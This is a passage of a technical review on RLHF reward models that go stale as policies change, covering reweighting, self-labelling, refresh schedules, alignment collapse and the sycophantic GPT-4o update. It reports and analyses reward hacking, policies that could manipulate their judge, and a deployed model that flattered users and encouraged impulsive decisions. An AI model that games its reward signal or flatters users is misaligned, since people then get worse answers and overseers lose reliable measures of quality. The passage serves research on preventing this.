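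The main measure was expected calibration error. This is the average gap, across ten groups of answers sorted by predicted probability, between the average prediction and the share of correct answers. The judge's error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary AI judge built on the same model. Throughout the run, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to get high scores for wrong answers. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards.

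This is good evidence that a fixed judge can remain useful as the policy changes, but better calibration may not be the reason. The ordinary judge's average score also stayed within a fairly narrow range, 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth, and the policy trained with it reached 75.5%, which was not significantly different from the result with the better-calibrated judge. Both judges were much larger than the policy and answered a factual question whose correct answer does not depend on who wrote the solution.

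The study used one random seed, one small policy and only mathematics, and the researchers' company built the judge. The judge was also less reliable on difficult problems. When the researchers trained on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that reward models can lose accuracy when the difficulty or subject of the questions changes. A developer who changes the mix of prompts should therefore repeat the audit, even if the policy has barely changed.

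### Telling the causes apart

Disappointing results may have nothing to do with the judge. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), training collapsed when a model was updated four times on each batch of answers, but was stable when the model learned only from fresh answers. Huang and colleagues saw the size of the gradient spike briefly just before one collapse. Software errors can produce similar symptoms. *Probe the Harness* (2026) found that the setup of an experiment on old data, including which policy's probabilities were used in PPO's ratio, could change the result or its interpretation.

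The most useful comparison is between the judge's scores and trusted scores for the same current answers. If the judge's scores rise while the trusted scores fall, the judge is at fault. If both fall, the likely cause is the optimisation. When the judge is at fault, relabelling some of the old pairs can show whether it has gone stale or was always wrong. The table describes the typical pattern for each fault, but more than one can occur at once.

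| Check | Stale judge | Judge that was always wrong | Optimisation fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with trusted labels on old pairs | High | Low | High |
| Agreement with trusted labels on current pairs | Low | Low | High, if the answers are still readable |
| Judge's scores during training | Rise | Rise | Stall, swing or collapse |
| Trusted quality during training | Rises, then falls | Improves little, or falls from early on | Falls along with the judge's scores |
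| KL divergence from the judged policy | Usually large | Large or small | Often jumps suddenly |
| Effective sample size of training batches | Can be normal | Can be normal | Often collapses before the scores do |
| First thing to try | Collect judgments on current answers | Correct the instructions or the fitting, then relabel | Lower the learning rate, use fresher answers and check the code |

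## Correcting old feedback without new judgments

When an audit shows that a reward model is out of date, the direct remedy is to have people judge the policy's current answers. Several methods try to avoid collecting these new judgments. Some give more weight to stored judgments of answers that resemble the policy's current ones. Others train the reward model on the policy's new, unlabelled answers.

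### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues designed off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM) for the problem they had identified, that the best fit to the starting model's answers is not the best fit to later ones. It works in rounds:

1. Fit a reward model to the stored pairs, and train the policy against it with PPO.
2. Calculate each stored pair's importance weight under the current policy.
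3. Refit the reward model to the same pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near it.
5. Reset the optimiser and the network that predicts expected scores for PPO, then train the policy again.

On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs the current policy would write. With unlimited pairs, the refit therefore finds the best reward model for current answers. With limited pairs, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight grows tenfold, keeping the same guarantee takes about 100 times as many pairs.

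The judge that measures only length shows both the benefit and the limit of weighting old pairs. It learned a slope of 0.6 from answers of length 1, 2 and 3. With β at 0.1, the first round moves the average length from 2 to 3.5, where the best slope would be 0.3. Weighting puts nearly all the weight on pairs that compare lengths 2 and 3, which lowers the slope to 0.5. No weighting can lower it further, because the data contain no longer answers. The table continues the example, with the KL reference moving after every round.

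| Judge | Length after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | True value after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refitted | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 0.45 |
| Refitted to weighted old pairs | 4.75 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 1.25 |
| Refitted to new judgments | 4.25 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2.47 |

Weighting slows the policy's overshoot past the best length, 5, but does not prevent it.

In experiments with language models, OCRM did much better than ordinary training. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs and later scored the trained policies' answers. The table shows how often those answers scored higher than reference answers.

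| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot requests, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

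The first row averages three runs, and the others are from one run each. On summaries, ordinary training and three rounds of OCRM used the same number of new answers, but the two refits lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and final judge, the win rate still rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

### How much the weights contribute

These results support the whole procedure but provide little evidence about the weighting alone. Ackermann and colleagues separated the effects of some components in single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries.

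| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimiser and value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two rounds of OCRM gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. The third round gained more points, but it also moved the reference a second time.

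The weights could hardly have done much, because the team flattened them almost completely. Raw weights vary so widely that a few pairs would dominate the fit, so the team raised each one to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become e^100 times more likely (about 10^43) then gets a weight of

(e^100)^0.001 = e^0.1 ≈ 1.1

The main experiments flattened large weights even further by dividing the current probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability, which caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies. Since 10^0.001 is 1.002, no pair could gain more than 0.2% in weight. A pair that had become e^100 times less likely kept a weight of 0.90. In the length example, an exponent of 0.001 would leave the slope at 0.6, the same as without reweighting.

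The team describes the exponent as roughly averaging the ratio over an answer's tokens. The chatbot answers had 106 tokens, so averaging would need an exponent of 1/106, or 0.009, about nine times the one the team used. The win rate showed no trend as the exponent increased. Without the cap, it was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weights caused the gain, a thirtyfold change in the exponent should probably have had a clearer effect.

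The published ablations do not include a reward model refit with equal weights, so they cannot separate the effect of reweighting from that of retraining. Retraining alone could reduce the advantage a policy has gained by exploiting the old reward model's quirks, because the new model may have different ones.

If the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β), then moving the reference to that policy and optimizing again with the same scores brings the total factor to e^(2 × score/β). Two rounds therefore have the same optimum as one round with β halved. The team found that a weaker penalty improved PPO, but no value of β they tried matched OCRM. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so their results may also depend on the path training takes.

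*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers another explanation, based on the same summarisation task. It argues that resetting the reference helps training settle in flat regions, where small changes to the network barely alter the reward. This requires training to continue after the reward stops rising. OCRM likewise worked better with 100,000 new answers between refits than with shorter intervals, although in theory it should be refitted after every update. Ackermann and colleagues instead suspect that longer intervals helped because PPO's newly reset value network is inaccurate early in each round.

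The weights do matter in the team's small demonstration with points on a plane, where the team used them at full strength and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum. For long answers from a policy that has changed a lot, the raw weights vary too much to use, and the flattened ones have very little effect.

### Weighting pairs in DPO

DPO has no reward model to refit, but developers can weight the stored pairs in its loss. *WPO* (2024) proposes weighted preference optimisation, which multiplies each pair's loss by the probabilities that the current policy assigns to its two answers. Pairs that the policy is more likely to write therefore count for more.

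Weighted preference optimisation is only a partial correction because it doesn't account for how often each answer appeared in the data. Suppose the starting model wrote answer A 10% of the time and answer B 0.1% of the time, and the current policy writes each 1% of the time. Importance weighting would give A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 10, so they would count equally overall. Weighted preference optimisation gives both the same weight, so A still counts 100 times as much as B. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method is exact only if the model that wrote the data gave every answer the same probability. It is still a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model wrote the answers. In their tests, it beat DPO in three of four summarisation settings, by 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points, and did worse in both chatbot settings.

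Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the full ratio. Their argument starts from an approximation of the DPO loss for small gaps:

DPO loss ≈ 0.69 − (β × gap)/2 + (β × gap)²/8

The middle term rewards a larger gap, and the squared term limits it. On answers from the current policy, the squared term acts like a KL penalty. On old answers, this holds only while the policy is close to the starting model. In an example with four possible answers, the squared term could push against the KL penalty when β was small. With importance weights, the two pushed in nearly the same direction.

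The team capped the weights to keep training stable. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by a gold model, a cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of around 92%. When β was low, most competing methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while weighted DPO kept improving or stayed level. With GPT-4 as the judge on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, weighted DPO's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's.

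The weights may help largely by slowing training. Earlier experiments showed that DPO tends to make both stored answers less likely. If each becomes a tenth as likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.01 and the pair almost stops affecting training. Nguyen and colleagues observed this decline and compare it to early stopping. With little else to limit it, their policy settled at about 30 nats from the starting model. This slowing helps a developer who has no trusted judgments to show when to stop, but it gives the policy no information about answers outside the stored pairs.

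### A judge that reads the policy's hidden states

Reweighting uses only stored answers, but the policy produces new ones throughout training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, R2M, that uses these new answers to update the reward model at every step. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a network computes for each token before producing its output. The team had found that these states were more alike for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels.

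A small added layer combines the hidden states with the reward model's summary of the answer. At the start of training, the score depends only on that summary. The weight on the hidden states then rises gradually, matching the summary's weight halfway through training unless the developer caps it at a lower level.

After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair. It trains the added layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged. Scores within each group of answers tend to become almost identical late in training, so a second loss spreads them out.

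The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. All the trained policies used RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Fixed | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Fixed, after more training on labelled pairs | 22.8% | 30.5% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 23.2% | 31.0% |
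| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% |

The hidden states appear to matter, since the Llama policy reached only 25.4% when the team replaced them with random noise, below the result with a fixed reward model. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, while updating only the scoring layer on its own rankings lowered it to 66.9%.

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, from 72.3% to as much as 78.6%, which is surprising because the method adds no labels. But this test did not measure accuracy on answers the policy wrote late in training, which is where an outdated reward model fails. Because the reward model reads the policy's hidden states, training could also, in principle, raise the policy's score by favouring states that the reward model overrates.

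### Judges that learn from their own scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, tested a method called SAVE that does not need access to the policy's internals. SAVE adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt, and uses this prediction as an anchor. It trains the reward model to raise the scores of answers above the anchor and lower the scores of answers below it. Early in training, it leaves out answers close to the anchor because their labels are the least certain. After updating the reward model, SAVE rescores the answers, filters them again in the same way, and trains the policy on those that remain.

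Across six reward-model benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with Qwen3-4B as the policy, and to 76.7% with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. Further training on stored labelled pairs gave 76.4%. Freezing the Qwen3 policy lowered the average to 76.5%, so the policy's changing answers seem to have helped.

Small design changes made a large difference. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, as R2M does, brought almost no improvement. Wang and colleagues explain that both answers may be equally good, and contrasting them then trains the reward model on superficial differences. Replacing the learned anchor with the actual average score of each group lowered accuracy to about 69%. The method needs close monitoring because a plausible-looking change can turn a one-point gain into a seven-point loss.

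The same tests included R2M, which helped less than it had in its own paper. With Qwen2.5-3B and GRPO, R2M raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 in the original experiments. The two sets of experiments used different reward models and benchmark opponents, so the figures are not directly comparable. SAVE raised the win rate by 1.5 points in the same tests as R2M's 1.1-point gain, and training a fresh policy against the finished SAVE reward model raised it by 3.9.

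A model can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write answers, score them using a judging prompt, and train on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. Its judging also improved, whereas a frozen reward model would have stayed the same.

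That improvement was only a by-product of training the model to answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, which trains judging directly. The same model also evaluates its own judgments, and training favours the better ones. According to the survey, the method does this because a judge that stops improving limits feedback quality and leads to reward hacking.

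### Errors that the judge and policy share

The main objection to all self-labelling is that it adds no information about what people want, because the new labels depend only on the old judge and the new answers. If the judge overrates flattery, it will label flattering answers as better, and training on those labels will reinforce the mistake.

In the length example, the judge wrongly predicts that 77% of people prefer length 12 to length 10. If it labels such pairs itself, it always picks length 12. It can fit these labels better only by increasing its slope, so self-training moves its prediction towards 100% without changing any rankings.

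The same can happen when a model's own confidence serves as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses and defends this approach. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and each round uses that policy as its reference. With β at 1, the optimal next policy squares every probability and rescales the results. An answer that starts at 60%, with a single alternative at 40%, rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This is valuable if the model's most likely answer is usually right, because the model then gives it more reliably, but when that answer is wrong, the model comes to give it almost every time.

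Ackermann and colleagues tested another kind of self-labelling as a baseline. The policy wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. Answers from the largest group counted as better than answers from the other groups. Policies trained with the resulting reward model did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. For Pythia 1B on summaries, they scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%. The team had to reimplement the method, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that people would prefer them.

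*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns in general terms that a judge and policy that adapt to each other may settle into shared shortcuts. It cites experiments with a method called URPO, in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge. The survey concludes that human preference data remain necessary.

The objection does not apply to OCRM or weighted DPO, because they train only on the original labels. But those labels may contain too little information about the answers the model gives now.

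One argument for self-labelling is that a judge can hold information it does not yet use consistently. If its mistakes are independent from answer to answer, training on many of its labels can average them out. This could explain part of the gain in accuracy from R2M and SAVE, but it gives no reason to expect training to correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Another approach is to train the judge and policy against each other. The survey describes adversarial methods that train the policy to find answers the judge overrates and train the judge to score those answers lower. Wang and colleagues interpret SAVE in a similar way, and prove that under certain conditions, training the policy also finds answers that are hard for the reward model. But SAVE takes its labels from the reward model's own scores, and finding an answer the judge overrates helps only if something outside the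 judge shows that the score is too high.

### When outcomes can be checked

Mathematics and programming often provide such a check. PRIME, a method published by Cui and colleagues in 2025, uses verified outcomes to update its judge throughout training. The judge estimates the value of each step in a solution, though it is trained only on labels for whole solutions.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) explains how this is possible. The judge is a language model, and its score for a solution is the log ratio between the probability it assigns to the solution and the probability a reference model assigns. This log ratio is a sum over tokens, so training the total to predict whether the solution is correct also gives every token a score. If three steps contribute 2, −3 and 0.5, the total is −0.5 and the second step looks like the mistake. In the paper's experiments, adding labels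 for individual steps did not improve results further.

The shared-error objection does not apply to PRIME for anything the program can verify. If the judge overrates a type of wrong solution, the next batch of outcomes lowers that type's score. The program checks only outcomes, so a lucky guess still counts as correct. PRIME also helps little where no program can check the answer. When Wang and colleagues tested it on open-ended requests, both policies ended below their starting scores on AlpacaEval.

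Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, combine checked outcomes with a judge's own votes. For each step of a task, the judge votes three times, giving 1 for a useful step and −1 for a poor one. The outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Then

step reward = outcome + average vote

reward for each vote = step reward × vote

Suppose the task failed, but two of three votes called a step useful. The step reward is −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. Each favourable vote gets a reward of −0.67 and the unfavourable vote gets 0.67, so training moves the judge towards the outcome and away from its own majority vote. If all three votes are favourable, the step reward is 0 and the judge learns nothing. This avoids penalising good steps in attempts that failed for other reasons, but it leaves the judge's most consistent mistakes uncorrected.

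Training the judge alongside the policy, instead of keeping the judge fixed, raised the policy's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6% in text-based household tasks and from 48.3% to 49.6% for an agent operating a computer. The judge's accuracy on individual steps improved by 5.4 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively.

For tone, helpfulness or harmlessness, only trusted judgments can provide the outside check. A developer who updates a judge on its own labels should keep a frozen copy of the original judge and compare both versions with people's choices on the policy's current answers. The developer can then retrain the judge on those choices.

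## Collecting new judgments and retraining the judge

New human judgments of the policy's current answers provide the information that reweighting and self-labelling lack. Developers can collect them on a regular schedule or whenever an audit finds that the judge has become less accurate. Either way, they have to decide what to keep from earlier rounds.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new feedback about once a week for five weeks. Its reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which the team attributed to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. The team therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from its best policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies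 on the combined data. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

The weekly rounds added 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness to the 96,000 the team already had. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones, but the new models also had more data and better training settings. So the team trained two more policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all covered answers from the original model. The other's were split equally among comparisons of those answers, comparisons of the original model's best answers out of several attempts (usually 16), and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

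This is strong evidence for collecting judgments of better answers as training proceeds, because both policies used the same number of labels. It is weaker evidence that those answers need to come from the latest policy, since the original model wrote two thirds of the mixture.

Better answers are also harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-several sampling, and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. Even with weekly updates, the reward models did not correctly predict how much improvement crowdworkers saw during training.

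Meta did something similar on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model with RLHF. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. It also kept public preference data from other models in the mixture because it had seen no harm from it.

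Meta also learned to keep old answers for training the policy. Meta trained version 3 only on the best answers from version 2, and version 3 became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds. Meta reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

### How quickly a production judge ages

A later Meta project measured how much accuracy a reward model loses between batches. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared answers by how engaging they were, and the team retrained its reward model as new batches arrived. The table shows how often four versions of the reward model agreed with annotators (guessing would score 50%) on each batch from late 2024.

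| Newest batch used in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On pairs from existing conversations, the September reward model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing within a month, then got no worse. Its accuracy on pairs from annotators' own live chats fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing.

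The December reward model was accurate on all four batches, so the labels from different months did not conflict much. This consistency fits stale feedback better than a change in the annotators' standard. But as the policy changed, the product also gained features such as image generation, and the mix of users and characters may have shifted. Test pairs from a batch may also resemble that batch's training pairs in ways that make a reward model look more accurate on its own batch.

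Noisy test labels can hide the benefit of refreshing a judge. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs with one randomly chosen label each. Its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 60.2% on test pairs with a single label, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three annotators had agreed. A developer who tests a refreshed judge should therefore collect several labels for each test pair.

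Even a recently trained reward model can support only a limited amount of training. Version 12's win rate over the previous version, as measured by the reward model, rose to 70.7% on user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic it dropped to 43.7%. When Meta tested version 12 on real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This rule limits how far the policy moves before the next refresh, but it is based largely on this one failure.

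Prompts can also become outdated, because each prompt in a chat includes earlier turns that some version of the model wrote. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older models. Using the recent prompts raised one measure of engagement by 10.6% and a second measure by 1.6%.

Companies rarely publish this much detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, but gives no schedule for refreshing the reward signals.

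### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Commercial projects change many things at once, so they cannot show which parts of a refresh matter. Wolf and colleagues varied the parts separately. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer to each. The researchers then fitted a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and trained the policy against it. They ran nearly every variant eight times.

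| Decision after each round | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which preference pairs to use | The newest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or all pairs | All pairs did best |
| Which reward model to use | The newest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to restart the policy | The starting model, the previous round's policy, or a point between them | The starting model was the most reliable |

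When the team restarted the policy from the starting model, four rounds produced better results than one, regardless of how the team combined the pairs. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Using all the pairs helped most between 50 and 200 nats.

Some of that advantage came from having more data, since the fourth reward model was trained on 4,000 pairs and the first on only 1,000. But a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first, whose pairs came from the starting model, so judging newer answers helped even with the same amount of data. The experiment did not test whether 4,000 labels on the starting model's answers would have worked as well.

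With 70 million parameters, combining old and new reward models worked less well than combining their training data. With 160 million, using the average or the lowest of the models' scores gave results close to those from combined data by the fourth round.

The restarting point mattered because policies that had overoptimised were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since a better reward model can't reinforce good answers that the policy has stopped writing. Restarting partway between the previous round's starting and finishing parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

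Most variants improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Ideally, repeated refreshing would reach a stable point, where refitting the reward model to the new policy's answers leaves it unchanged. The known guarantees of steady progress towards such a point apply only when small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy. Wolf and colleagues point out that training with PPO generally breaks this condition.

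Retraining the judge only on new pairs can make the policy oscillate, and keeping the old pairs can prevent this. Suppose the judge measures only length, and the policy restarts from an average length of 2 in every round, with β at 0.05. The first judge has a slope of 0.6, which moves the policy to length 5, where the best slope is 0. A second judge fitted only to the new pairs therefore has a slope of 0 and leaves the policy at length 2. The pairs collected there bring back the slope of 0.6, so the policy alternates between 5 and 2 forever. If the second judge is fitted to all the pairs instead, its slope is about 0.3, which moves the policy to 3.5. The best slope at 3.5 is also 0.3, so later rounds change nothing.

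### A policy that shapes its own judge

Refreshing also creates a feedback loop, because the policy writes the answers used to retrain its judge. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this loop can make refreshing fail, which they call alignment collapse. The policy exploits an error in the judge, and people label the resulting answers. By the time retraining has corrected that error, the policy has moved on to answers that the judge misjudges in other ways.

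They trace it to a term missing from the policy's gradient. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the judge's. J is the policy's objective (its average score minus the KL penalty), L is the judge's loss on the policy's answers, and φ* is the judge that minimises this loss. Changing the policy then has two effects on its objective:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

where

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)

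Ordinary training uses only ∂J/∂θ, which treats the judge as fixed. The missing term, which accounts for the next refit, combines how the judge's parameters would shift if the policy's outputs changed with how that shift would change the policy's average score.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy that takes the next refit into account would usually become more honest rather than manipulate its judge, because the new labels are accurate. An overrated answer's score falls once people have judged it, so a policy that anticipates the refit gains nothing by writing it. If the refitted judge's average score on current answers equals their average true value, the policy can raise its score after the refit only by writing better answers.

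This argument is weaker when the judge learns from comparisons, because the scores then have no fixed zero. In the length example, refitting the judge on answers with average length L gives a slope of 1 − 0.2L and an average score of L × (1 − 0.2L). Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximised this score would stop at length 2.5, half the best length, because longer answers would lower the refitted slope. Gauthier and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each answer with one from a reference model. If the reference answers have length 2, the slope becomes 0.8 − 0.1L and the policy stops at length 4, where the true value is 2.4 out of a possible 2.5.

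Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to each answer's score. For a judge that learns from numerical values, it is

correction = −(score − true value) × (length of the score's gradient)²

The gradient is taken with respect to the judge's parameters, so its length measures how easily one more training example would change the score. Scores fall for overrated answers and rise for underrated ones. The approximation considers only how judging an answer would change that answer's own score, so it leaves out any reward for making the judge score other answers higher. That reward would create the incentive to manipulate the judge.

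Developers don't know the true values, so a second version uses the last refit as a clue:

correction = score from the current judge − score from the previous judge

If the last refit lowered an answer's score from 2 to 1.7, the judge probably still overrates it, and the correction is −0.3. FPO multiplies either correction by a chosen strength before adding it. For preference pairs, the second version similarly estimates the judge's error from changes in the difference between the two scores.

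### What the two win rates measure

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same Llama model labelled pairs in place of people to retrain the judge. Qwen3.5-9B then compared how the trained policies answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

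| FPO compared with ordinary refreshing | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction uses true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction uses the last refit | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% is not a fair estimate of what foresight adds. The correction used the simulated person's ratings of all eight answers, while ordinary refreshing used a preference label only for the answer it had selected. A developer who could collect that many judgments could use them to select answers directly. The simulated person was also the model from which the policy had started, and it rated answers by the probability it assigned them, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

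The 54.6% figure is more relevant to practice because the version that produced it needs no extra judgments, but the effect is small. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.03, one-sided), and the team trained each policy only once. Still, the estimated error had the right sign in 93% of cases, so the method did capture real information about the judge's mistakes.

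### Why one study found improvement and the other collapse

The clearest collapse occurred in a simulation where the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space and the true value peaked at one point. With ordinary refreshing, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. The simulation differed in several ways from Wolf and colleagues' most successful design.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
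|---|---|---|
| Judge | Language model with 70 million parameters | Network with two hidden layers of 32 units |
| Data kept | All pairs from all rounds | The last 50 samples |
| Policy | Restarted in each round | Continued throughout |
| Number of refreshes | 4 | 4,000 |
| Result | Steady improvement | Collapse |

Gauthier and colleagues varied the judge's size and its training data separately. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every past sample did too, even with the small judge, but keeping only the last 500 did not help consistently. A small judge trained only on recent samples must lose accuracy in one region to gain it in another, and the policy can return to a region that the judge no longer scores correctly.

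The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest. The worst design that Wolf and colleagues tested also limited the data and continued from the previous policy, and it too failed to recover. In the Llama experiment, Gauthier and colleagues retrained only the judge's final layer, which limits how much retraining can correct. FPO might help less if a developer retrains the whole judge on all the data.

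A larger judge or a longer memory cannot supply information about situations that the policy never encounters during training. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports on driving policies whose judge learned from the policies' own drives. The judge was already unreliable in Boston, which was not a training city. After refreshing, the correlation between its ranking of driving plans there and the true ranking fell to between 0.13 and 0.44. When developers collect new judgments, they should therefore include prompts from every setting where they will use the model.

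### Recent feedback that misled

New judgments can also fail to reflect what the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

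A modest change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.8 points higher on user ratings. With equal weights, the flattering answer is 0.2 points behind. If the developer raises the weight of user ratings to 1.5, it is 0.2 points ahead. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the optimal policy goes from flattering the user 12% of the time to 88%.

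These ratings were not stale. They came from people using ChatGPT and may have accurately recorded what those people liked at the time. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release relied partly on similar evidence. OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since said it will add one and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

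Meta was more cautious with signals from users. Nie and colleagues found them noisy even after heavy filtering, so they kept trained annotators' choices as the main reward. To help select training examples, and only for that, the researchers used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. But the annotators were also judging how engaging an answer was, which can differ from how good it is for the user.

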